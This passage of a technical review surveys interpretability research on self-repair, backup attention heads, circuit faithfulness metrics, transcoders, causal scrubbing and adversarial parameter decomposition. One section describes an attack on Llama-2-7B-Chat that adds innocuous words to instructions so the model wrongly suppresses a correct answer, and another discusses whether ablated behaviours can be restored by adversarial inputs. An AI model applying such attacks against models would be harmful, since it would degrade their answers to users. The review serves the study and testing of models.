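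*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that components oppose one another in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer's output partly cancelled that of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

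### Where the two accounts conflict

The accounts disagree about what a backup does before the ablation. Gong and colleagues describe it as a dormant part that becomes important once the primary set is removed. Ahmad and colleagues say the coupling was active all along and looks like a rescue only because the ablation is all-or-nothing.

Gong and colleagues use head 6 in layer 10 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012 for the same head, too small to distinguish from zero. But they left one name mover untouched, swapped signals instead of deleting them, and counted indirect as well as direct effects. In an alternative version of their analysis, all ten heads had reliable slopes. The two results for this head may therefore conflict because the methods differed.

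Both accounts can also be true of the same component. In the formula from the dormancy proof, z = q + (1 − q) × b, the backup contributes 1 − q. If q falls gradually from 1 to 0, that contribution rises linearly, as the affine law predicts. The backup contributes nothing in the intact model, where q = 1, but it is already coupled to the primary signal.

Gong and colleagues' own data fit this reading. When they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average output of the documented backups grew almost linearly, by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and finally 15.0 percent.

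However, "opposition" describes the negative name movers better than the backups. The negative name movers push against the correct name in the intact model and can do so less when the name movers are removed. As a group, the backups already favoured the correct name slightly and favoured it more after the removal. Their slopes may be negative, but "reduced opposition" is a poor description of that change.

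*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of change in another model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text, backup heads contributed more. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of words that earlier heads have promoted, had almost stopped doing so by the tenth removal.

The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place but cut their direct input to the later heads. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, but the backup heads did not compensate. The backups must therefore respond to something other than that direct input, though they could still respond steadily to the retrieval heads through an indirect path. In the IOI test by Ahmad and colleagues, one head's curved response became nearly straight once they also controlled another head that passed the signal on.

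A finer version of the dose experiment could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers would weaken the name movers in many small steps and record each backup's contribution on each prompt. If the coupling is always active, the contribution should start changing at the first step, and the early slope should roughly predict its value at full ablation. If the backup switches on, its contribution should stay flat until the signal falls below some threshold.

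The results for each prompt need to be kept separate because, if each head switched on at a different dose for each prompt, the average could still look like a straight line. Both published dose experiments on IOI report averages, so they can't rule this out. Holding possible intermediaries at their original outputs would then show how the signal reaches each backup.

### Why training produces redundancy

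Nobody has established why training produces this redundancy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them, may encourage redundancy, as Wang and colleagues suspected. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary.

McGrath and colleagues offer another conjecture, that training updates occasionally break a component and so favour networks that can cope. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers refine a draft answer held in the residual stream. If one head does not perform a task, the sign that the task still needs doing stays in the stream, and a later head can respond to it. In support, they note that the backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text. The backups also copy names in IOI when researchers feed them the residual stream that the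 name movers normally receive. However, heads with very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have such replacements, which counts against the suggestion.

Some of the redundancy may come from studying narrow tasks. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce two components with identical roles across all text, but components with different overall roles can overlap on a task as specific as IOI.

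Training also rewards correct outputs without specifying which components must produce them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines training runs of Pythia models that differ only in their random seed. In every run of the 410-million-parameter model, the three attention heads most important for making verbs agree with their subjects changed during training. In one run, the mechanism behind this behaviour changed temporarily without making the model worse at it.

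Mathematical models give mixed results on whether training should leave redundant attention heads in place. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) solves a simplified one-layer network in which redundant heads keep adding noise unless the attention mechanism suppresses them. The paper contrasts this with earlier work on a different task, where redundant heads became harmless.

Training produces the opposition between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation 5 percent of the way through training OLMo 7B, an open model, but found consistent cancellation by 21 percent. GPT-2 shows self-repair on the IOI task without this opposition between layers, so self-repair does not depend on it.

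### Self-repair and adversarial inputs

If a behaviour survives an ablation on ordinary prompts, the intervention has failed, and researchers do not need adversarial prompts to show it. If they then ablate the backup components too and the behaviour disappears, the earlier self-repair is a reason to look for other routes to the behaviour. It does not show that another route exists or that any prompt, adversarial or not, can activate one.

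A self-repair score can be high even when the effect is completely lost. In the anti-erasure example, the head added 1.0 and the neuron subtracted 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. After the ablation, both contributions are gone and the net is zero. The formula still gives a self-repair of 0.7, but there is no spare route for an attacker to use.

To find out whether prompts can restore the behaviour, researchers need to search for such prompts on the ablated model and run the same search on a control model that never had the behaviour. Gong et al. and Ahmad et al. drew their IOI prompts from fixed templates and did not search for prompts that would restore the behaviour.

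## Why do circuits miss routes that the network can use?

A circuit can miss a route because the test data never activate that route, because the search favours small circuits, or because the units of analysis do not match the steps of the computation. In all three cases, the circuit may still match the network almost perfectly on ordinary inputs. Ablating the name movers reveals backup heads on ordinary prompts, but a route that needs an unusual input still has no effect on those prompts.

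### A network with two routes

Suppose a network scores some behaviour by taking the larger of two routes:

y = max(A, B), where A = 4u and B = 3v

Here u is 1 if the input contains an ordinary feature and 0 otherwise, and v is defined the same way for a rare feature. The behaviour appears when y is at least 2. A real network could compute the maximum with one extra neuron, because max(A, B) = A + max(0, B − A).

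| Input contains | Route A | Route B | Intact output | Output with A cut | Output with both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feature only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare feature only | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both features | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

If the test data never contain the rare feature, cutting A lowers every score to 0 and the behaviour seems to be gone. But an input with the rare feature then scores 3, and the behaviour returns.

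On ordinary data, no ablation can distinguish B from a unit that connects to nothing. B is always 0 there, so zero, mean and resample ablation all replace a 0 with another 0. Conditional co-ablation also fails, because ablating B after A changes nothing further. In the previous section's OR gate, both units were on, so ablating them together revealed the backup. Here, even on an input with both features, ablating B alone leaves the output at 4.

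Adding a few rare inputs to the test would barely change the averages. Suppose 999 of 1,000 inputs have only the ordinary feature and one has only the rare feature. The intact network's average score is (999 × 4 + 3) / 1,000 = 3.999. A circuit that contains only route A averages 3.996, or 99.9 percent of that, and cutting A lowers the network's average to 0.003. Route A looks like the whole explanation by both measures, but the network still produces the behaviour on the rare input after A is cut.

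Anyone could find B in a network this small by reading the weights, but a language model has billions of weights, so researchers have to use data to decide where to look.

### Worst cases within the original task

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked beyond average differences by searching for the inputs on which a circuit and its model differ most. They tested three published circuits, two of them in GPT-2 Small. Of those two, the IOI circuit chooses a name, and the other completes phrases such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third circuit, in a small four-layer model, predicts the next parameter in a Python function's half-written documentation (docstring).

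They resample-ablated every edge outside the circuit, using values from a second, "corrupted" prompt. They then compared the full model's probabilities p with the circuit's probabilities q, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), summed over all possible next tokens

The divergence is 0 when the circuit and the model agree exactly. With natural logarithms, if the model is almost certain of one token, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.7 percent.

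The main test paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, making a million pairs. A second test used only matched pairs, as the researchers who discovered the circuits had done. The two prompts in a matched IOI pair, for instance, have the same object and place and differ only in the names.

| Circuit | Mean, any pair | Highest, any pair | Mean, matched | 99th percentile, matched | Highest, matched |
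|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The circuit for years did best. Even in its ten worst cases in the main test, its most likely answer matched the model's. Those cases also had an obvious cause, since only five endings are possible after 1694, while the corrupted prompts allowed almost any.

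The IOI circuit failed on harmless-looking prompts. In one matched example, Steven gives Alicia a kiss. The full model continues with "Alicia" and the circuit with "Steven". Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in normal contexts and become active around romantic objects. Such parts would be a real counterpart of route B. But a basketball appears in four of the ten worst cases in the main test, so romantic objects cannot explain all the failures.

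The main test probably exaggerates how much the circuits leave out, because values from another prompt can also cause errors in later layers. In seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst cases, the corrupted prompt was the same function, with a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" all seven times, although the real prompts did not contain it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the unrestricted pairing by arguing that the object and the place have no role in the published account of IOI, so changing them should do no harm if that account is complete. In the matched test, which avoids this dispute, the IOI circuit is much closer to the model on average, but its worst pair is still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

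The search was also modest. It ranked random draws from fixed templates, which offered only eight objects, and did not optimise the prompts. The researchers also calculated that, with 1,049 independent samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sampled divergences is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence. This bound does not cover the remaining 1 percent of inputs, or inputs drawn in a different way.

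Later work traced how the object can affect the answer. GPT-2 Small picks the wrong name on about 0.9 percent of IOI prompts, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes. The original IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. On the rest of the prompts the model got wrong, the circuit chose the correct name. A task score would count this as an improvement, but it means the circuit lacks whatever misleads the model.

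The researchers then looked for attention heads omitted from the circuit that would restore the mistakes. Adding 63 heads at particular positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on new prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3 percent agreement on errors.

The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit did not. For these, the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack", which restored the correct name in 107 cases. When they repeated the experiment but held the outputs of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name at their values from before the replacement, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the answer partly through heads that were already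 in the original circuit.

This is direct evidence of a missed route, since the object is absent from the published account. However, the route leads to wrong answers, and ordinary prompts do activate it. It did not show up in the average because the model rarely makes errors.

### When both names occur twice

According to the usual summary of the IOI circuit, the model finds all the names so far, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested prompts on which this rule should fail. They started from prompts in which John gives something to Mary and added "Mary was happy" before the final sentence. Both names now occur twice, so the rule leaves no name to output. GPT-2 Small still preferred "Mary" to "John" by about 89 to 11.

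The table shows the average margin for the correct name.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice, "John" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit also output "Mary", and by a larger margin than the full model. The researchers traced this to their test, which ablated everything outside the circuit. The IOI circuit includes the paths that carry information about a second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but not the matching paths for a second "Mary". With the "Mary" paths ablated, the heads could detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit suppressed "John" and output "Mary".

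Nainani and colleagues repeated the original circuit search on the new prompts to find out what the full model does. They found the same 26 heads, with more connections between them and the input. Adding 10 connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's margin to 77 percent of the full model's. For prompts with three Marys, adding 20 connections brought it to 79 percent.

The full model therefore detects both repetitions and must somehow select between them. The order of the names seems to matter. One head in layer 2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model's margin was 2.83 when "Mary" came first but 1.20 when "John" did. Even in the full model, two of the heads that steer attention away from a name attended mainly to the second "John", which may be why the model usually answers correctly. The researchers left the rest of the mechanism to future work.

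Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, because the new prompts need no new heads. An intervention that ablated the 26 heads would affect both kinds of prompt, but one that cut only the circuit's 110 edges would leave the extra 10 or 20 in place. These extra edges lead the model to suppress "Mary", the correct answer, so the circuit omits an influence on the behaviour rather than a spare way of producing it.

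### How the ablation changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's margin. They replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages and treated each head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied these choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Ablating edges instead of heads matches the circuit's definition more closely, but gave a median score well above 100 percent. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every token position lowered the scores again. Some choices gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

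The circuit's score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100 percent, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Dividing first and then averaging the percentages gives (75 + 200) / 2, or 137.5 percent. In the IOI data, scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

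Some of the differences arise because the ablations remove different information. Mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies between prompts. If every test prompt calls for a name, the parts of the network that make it output some name carry the same signal each time. Mean ablation preserves that signal even if the circuit leaves those parts out, but zero ablation destroys it, so a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include them.

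Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so that researchers know the true algorithm. One edge in their example carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needed that edge under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. A test can therefore miss a route whose signal never varies in the test data, for the same reason that it can miss route B. Swapping in the route's value from another test input changes nothing.

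*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes another way a test can make a circuit look better than it is. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, including connections that the search did not select. The components can then use these unselected connections to produce the right answer.

### Searches that reward small circuits

Automatic methods usually look for a small set of components that can do the task. In the two-route network, suppose the search adds a penalty λ for each route it keeps. Leaving out B loses 3 points on one input in 1,000, or 0.003 on average, so the search scores better without B whenever λ is above 0.003. Searches for connections to cut, including the one that chose 12 edges in GPT-2 Small, have a similar bias because they penalise each cut. On data without the rare feature, cutting B would add to the penalty and bring no benefit.

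In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make small circuits easier to find by forcing most of the weights to be zero while training transformers on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask over very small parts of the model, called nodes, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for circuit size. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary (dense) models with the same pretraining loss.

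One of these circuits helped predict two failures of the whole model. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects open brackets, averages that signal over the earlier text and compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text grows, so the model should close a very long nested list with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment raises the average, so the model should close a flat list with two brackets instead of one. The complete model made both errors, and dense models of similar ability also made the error on long lists.

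In February 2026 a researcher replicated the main findings on simple English sentences. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked easy to interpret. But further tests suggested that pruning can produce circuits that the original model does not use.

One test used a nonsense task. Where the sensible next word was "he" or "she", the circuit had to predict "is" if the sentence began with a man's name and "when" if it began with a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The larger size hints that the circuit is artificial, but nobody would know what size to expect for an unfamiliar behaviour.

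Other tests compared the same nodes before and after pruning. In one circuit for choosing a pronoun, an attention head attended equally to every token, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because pruning had kept only the head's nodes that respond to names. In another circuit, one node helped detect the gender of the first name after pruning, but in the full model its activation at the final token did not depend on that name.

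The clearest evidence of a missed route came from a simplified version of IOI. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", which refers to the first person. Every prompt used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so the model could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Only matching the first name works when both people have the same gender.

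The full model was correct on 81 percent of same-gender prompts, so it could not have relied on the second name alone. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required accuracy on the original prompts, but many of those circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender ones. The original prompts were too narrow to distinguish the two rules, and the search for small circuits often kept the wrong one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that a circuit can agree with the full model on one input while computing a very different function.

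These results count against the pruning method but leave open whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. The replication also replaced deleted nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. In hindsight, the researcher thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes. Gao and colleagues call mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

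Normalisation may also have helped the pruned circuits by amplifying what remained, as it does after a single ablation. When the researcher fixed the normalisation factors at their values in the full model, the pruned circuits had to be much larger. Fixing the factors also made circuits from the larger of two models perform better on same-gender prompts, but made those from the smaller model perform worse.

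Changing the pruning loss to reward agreement with the model, instead of correct answers, does not appear to be enough to solve the problem. Three of the IOI circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested came from methods that compare the circuit's output probabilities with the model's, but they reproduced only 11.4, 11.8 and 41.7 percent of the model's errors. The circuit that reproduced 41.7 percent had 6,498 edges, while the others had about 400 or fewer.

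Zhang and colleagues also gave the model's errors half the total weight in one such search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. Another possible remedy is to ablate random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside a circuit, as some parameter decomposition methods do.

### Units that skip steps

Researchers also build circuits from learned features instead of heads or neurons. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP layer using many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. This is meant to simplify circuits, because a feature that several layers build up together needs to appear only once.

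*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports that the same design can turn a computation with several steps into separate single steps. The researchers built a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, and each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

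max(0, a − b − 1), max(0, b − a − 1), max(0, c − d − 1), max(0, d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of the first two neurons outputs 1 and the other 0. If a and b are equal, both output 0. The other two neurons do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. It therefore outputs 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

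After training on all 16 possible inputs, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network perfectly using eight features, all of which read the original inputs. Four of them worked as a lookup table, in which each feature detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The transcoder's second-layer features were never active, but the real network cannot compute the answer when its second-layer neuron is ablated.

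The training loss encourages this shortcut. It penalises active features, but a feature that is already active can write to more layers with little added penalty. In one version, the penalty on a feature depends on the length of the vector formed by joining everything it writes. If two features each write a vector of length 1, their lengths add up to 2, while a single feature that writes both vectors has a length of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.

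The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true computation. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders, which are each limited to one layer, had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all the influence on the model's top answer to the first two layers, while the per-layer version spread it roughly evenly across layers. But the two Gemma transcoders came from different projects, so differences in training may explain some of the contrast.

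Even if a replacement gives the right output on every input, its steps matter for choosing where to intervene. Someone relying on the toy transcoder would see no reason to change the second layer, although ablating that layer's one neuron stops the network from giving the answer. A critic suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1, where a lookup table and the real network might give different outputs.

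### A forbidden word in Llama-2

Even a simple behaviour can depend on many components in a larger model. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) studies how Llama-2-7B-Chat completes a factual statement when told not to use a particular word. When the forbidden word was the right answer, the model's odds of giving it fell by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

They divided the model into 1,057 components that contribute directly to the final prediction: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP layers and the initial embedding. About 35 of these, 28 heads and 7 MLP layers, were responsible for the suppression. The heads differed in what they attended to and how they affected the output. Some of the important heads lowered the score of any word they attended to, and under some conditions they attended to words that the prompt had not forbidden.

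The researchers used this flaw to design an attack. They took a question that the model correctly answered with "California" and added two harmless words to the instructions, one of them "California". The model then gave a wrong answer, although "California" was not the forbidden word.

The researchers saw the attack as evidence that the behaviour may have no simple explanation. The attack worked on some prompts but not others, and they doubted that a 100-page paper could hold the rule for when it works. A critic replied that the attack suggested component analysis had worked, because the researchers had studied individual heads, found a faulty heuristic and correctly predicted how it would fail. The researchers agreed, provided that understanding means predicting some of the model's behaviour. They still thought the behaviour was too complicated to understand if that means always predicting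 the most likely next word.

Both readings fit the evidence. As with the bracket circuit, a partial account was enough to guide an adversarial search but not to rule out other failures. Unusually, the attack caused suppression where there should have been none. This shows that these heads respond to more than the instruction, but not that the model has another route to suppressing a word.

The researchers found no such attack for Llama-2-70B-Chat, ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4. The larger Llama model had 34 suppressing components, almost the same number as the smaller one. The researchers thought its components might be cleaner, but they found the model much harder to work with, so they may have missed an attack.

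### From a missed route to a failed intervention

Most of these studies tested whether a circuit can produce the behaviour by itself, but an intervention's success depends on what the network does without the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) measures both. Faithfulness is the share of performance that remains when researchers ablate everything except the circuit. A second score, "kill", compares the effect of ablating the circuit with that of ablating every component under study, and is 1 when the two effects are equal.

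Both scores still depend on the inputs. For a circuit that contains only route A in the two-route network, they are:

| Input contains | Faithfulness | Kill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feature only | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Both features | 4/4 = 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Rare feature only | 0/3 = 0 | 0/3 = 0 |

Only two of the studies tested what happens when a necessary part of the computation is missing. Gao and colleagues ablated their circuits in otherwise intact sparse models, and performance on the tasks fell severely. The transcoder researchers did something similar in their toy network. Most of the experiments on IOI instead kept the circuit and ablated the rest. The bracket and forbidden-word attacks changed the inputs to unaltered models. None of these experiments ablated a circuit and then searched for inputs that restore the behaviour.

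The three causes would probably lead to different failures. If pruning has assembled a circuit that the model does not use, ablating it should have little effect on the behaviour, and an ordinary test would reveal the mistake. The same is true if mismatched units lead researchers to edit the wrong layer. The failure is more dangerous when the data never activate a route, because the intervention can pass every ordinary test while the route still works.

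The results on IOI suggest where to look for such a route. Researchers could ablate the name movers and their backups, then test the model on prompts with repeated names and with many more objects than the original eight. If the model still chose the right name on some of these prompts far more often than a control model that had never learned the task, it would have another route outside the circuit.

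## Can a component-level account be tested adversarially?

When researchers say that some parts of a network do not matter on a given input, they predict that ablating any combination of those parts will leave the output unchanged. They can test this adversarially by searching for a combination that changes the output. In the main experiment so far, an account of a small language model partly withstood a weak search and failed a stronger one. The search varies which parts are ablated, not the inputs, so it does not show whether an edited model would resist adversarial prompts.

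The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so it covers only one combination of ablated components. This is one reason pruning a weight-sparse transformer can produce a circuit that the full model does not use.

### Two parts that cancel

Suppose a network computes the following output on some input:

y = 5 + A − B, where A = 3 and B = 3

| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
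| A on | 5 | 8 |
| A off | 2 | 5 |

An account that leaves out both A and B passes the usual test perfectly, because ablating both leaves the output at 5. But ablating either one alone changes the output by 3, so both count as important on this input under the stricter test.

The stricter test also allows partial ablations, which multiply A by a and B by b, where a and b are each between 0 and 1. The error is then 3 × |a − b|. Random values give an average error of 1, while a search finds the maximum of 3 by keeping one part and removing the other. The gap grows with the number of parts. With 100 such pairs, random values typically give a total error of about 12, because most of the errors cancel out, but the worst choice gives 300.

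Real networks do contain parts that oppose each other, such as the counterweights in chat models, so this is more than a theoretical worry.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) introduced a systematic but non-adversarial forerunner of this test. Researchers write their account as a graph of simple steps and state which part of the network carries out each one. An algorithm then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the account is right.

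For example, suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the account, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks the second number, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. On the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. The account gives no role to the third number or to another part, C, so their activations can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, choosing a random permitted replacement at each step, and makes all the replacements in the same run.

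The score compares the model's loss before and after:

performance recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − loss of the intact model)

The researchers tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two partial versions of their account recovered 88 and 84 percent of the model's performance. The full version, which was more specific and so permitted more replacements, recovered 72 percent.

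They also studied induction, in which a model that has seen "AB" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". In a two-layer model, a simple account of induction recovered only 35 percent. Revising the account so that the relevant heads compared three consecutive tokens instead of one, and adding further paths for information, raised this to 86 percent. The simple account had therefore left out paths that the model used.

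Causal scrubbing can still miss parts that cancel. By default, all the supposedly unimportant inputs to a step take their activations from the same random example. If two of these inputs, A and B, cancel because they are equal on every example, they still cancel after the replacement. Drawing their activations from different examples would expose the cancellation.

A false account can also score well. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model that has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" always scores 0, so the best policy is to guess in easy rounds and decline to answer in hard ones.

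Suppose someone claims that the model has the right answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing replaces each hard input with one that should, according to this claim, produce the same answer. Half the time, the replacement is an easy input on which the model gave that answer by chance. The scrubbed model then gets the hard question right, and its average score in hard rounds rises from 0 to 5. These extra points come from using the false claim to choose the replacements, and they can hide a drop in score caused by something else the account leaves out.

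Comparing outputs instead of average performance does not fully solve this. A comment on the appendix describes a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). A circuit with only the first term matches the network on every input, but it omits the two terms that cancel.

The researchers proposed an adversarial version, in which an opponent may add details to an account. If any addition changes the score considerably, the original account left out something important. They did not know how to combine two accounts that divide the network in incompatible ways, and they suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false account.

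Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the project mainly contributed negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability work a few months afterward. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Someone replied that other researchers had since used causal scrubbing on toy models with decent success.

### Splitting weights into pieces

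Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made an adversarial search part of the procedure that finds a network's parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, does not take heads or neurons as its units. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix. Given incoming activations x, its output is (v · x)u, which depends on x only along the direction v and always lies along the direction u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. The pieces and the remainder Δ sum to the original matrix.

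A separate network estimates the causal importance g of every piece at every token position, from 0 (safe to ablate) to 1 (necessary). The remainder always has an importance of 0. The network that estimates importance has eight layers of width 2,048, while the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has four layers of width 768.

The importance limits how far the test may ablate each piece. The method multiplies the piece by a mask m:

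m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is between 0 and 1

The mask can take any value from g to 1. If g is 0.4, for example, the mask can range from 0.4 to 1. If g is 0, it can range from 0 to 1, and if g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays fully on.

The method runs the model with the masked matrices and measures the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's. It chooses some values of r at random and others by gradient ascent, which calculates how a small change in each r would affect the divergence, then moves every r in the direction that increases it. After each step, it resets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, then repeats.

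Training adjusts the pieces and the importance network to minimise:

a × KL with adversarial masks + b × KL with random masks + penalties

The penalties favour low importance values and a small remainder. One also encourages training to split a piece that does two unrelated jobs. Without the adversarial term, Bushnaq and colleagues got decompositions in which a search could make the masked model's predictions worse than random.

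### A lookup table in disguise

The stricter test rules out a kind of false account that can otherwise look perfect. Suppose a network with one weight computes y = 2x and is trained on the inputs 1 and 3. Someone invents two parts, P₁ for the input 1 and P₃ for the input 3, each with a weight of 2, and adds a remainder of −2 so that the three weights sum to the real one. According to this account, only P₁ matters on the input 1 and only P₃ matters on the input 3.

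The correct output for the input 3 is 6.

| Parts switched on | Total weight | Output for the input 3 |
|---|---|---|
| P₃ | 2 | 6 |
| P₃, P₁ and the remainder | 2 | 6 |
| P₃ and P₁ | 4 | 12 |
| P₃ and the remainder | 0 | 0 |

The account is right when all the unimportant parts are on or all are off, but it fails when only one is on, because P₁ and the remainder cancel each other out.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general version, in which every training example gets its own made-up component. Anyone could build such a decomposition without looking inside the model, and it could reproduce the model's output on all the training data. But it would be a giant lookup table and would not explain how the model handles new inputs.

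Ruling out such tables also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second input, switching on both sets should still give the right output on each. In the toy example, switching on P₁ and P₃ together gives 12 instead of 6.

In practice, the method does not seem to produce lookup tables. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. But in transcoders, which are networks that imitate MLP layers, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

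### A model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 of these were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 pieces had an importance above zero at each token position, about 2 percent of the live ones.

Keeping only those pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training compute, so the selected pieces left out much of what the model learned later. With random masks, the loss was 2.84.

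The adversarial results depended heavily on how long the search ran.

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, using natural logarithms. After 160 steps, the ablated model was therefore worse than this uniform model, even though the search had changed only pieces that were wholly or partly unimportant according to the account.

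As with prompt attacks, these figures are lower bounds on the worst case. Stopping the search after 20 steps would have made the decomposition look much more robust than it was. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their search as relatively primitive and expect that better searches could help train more robust decompositions.

### Small graphs that fail under attack

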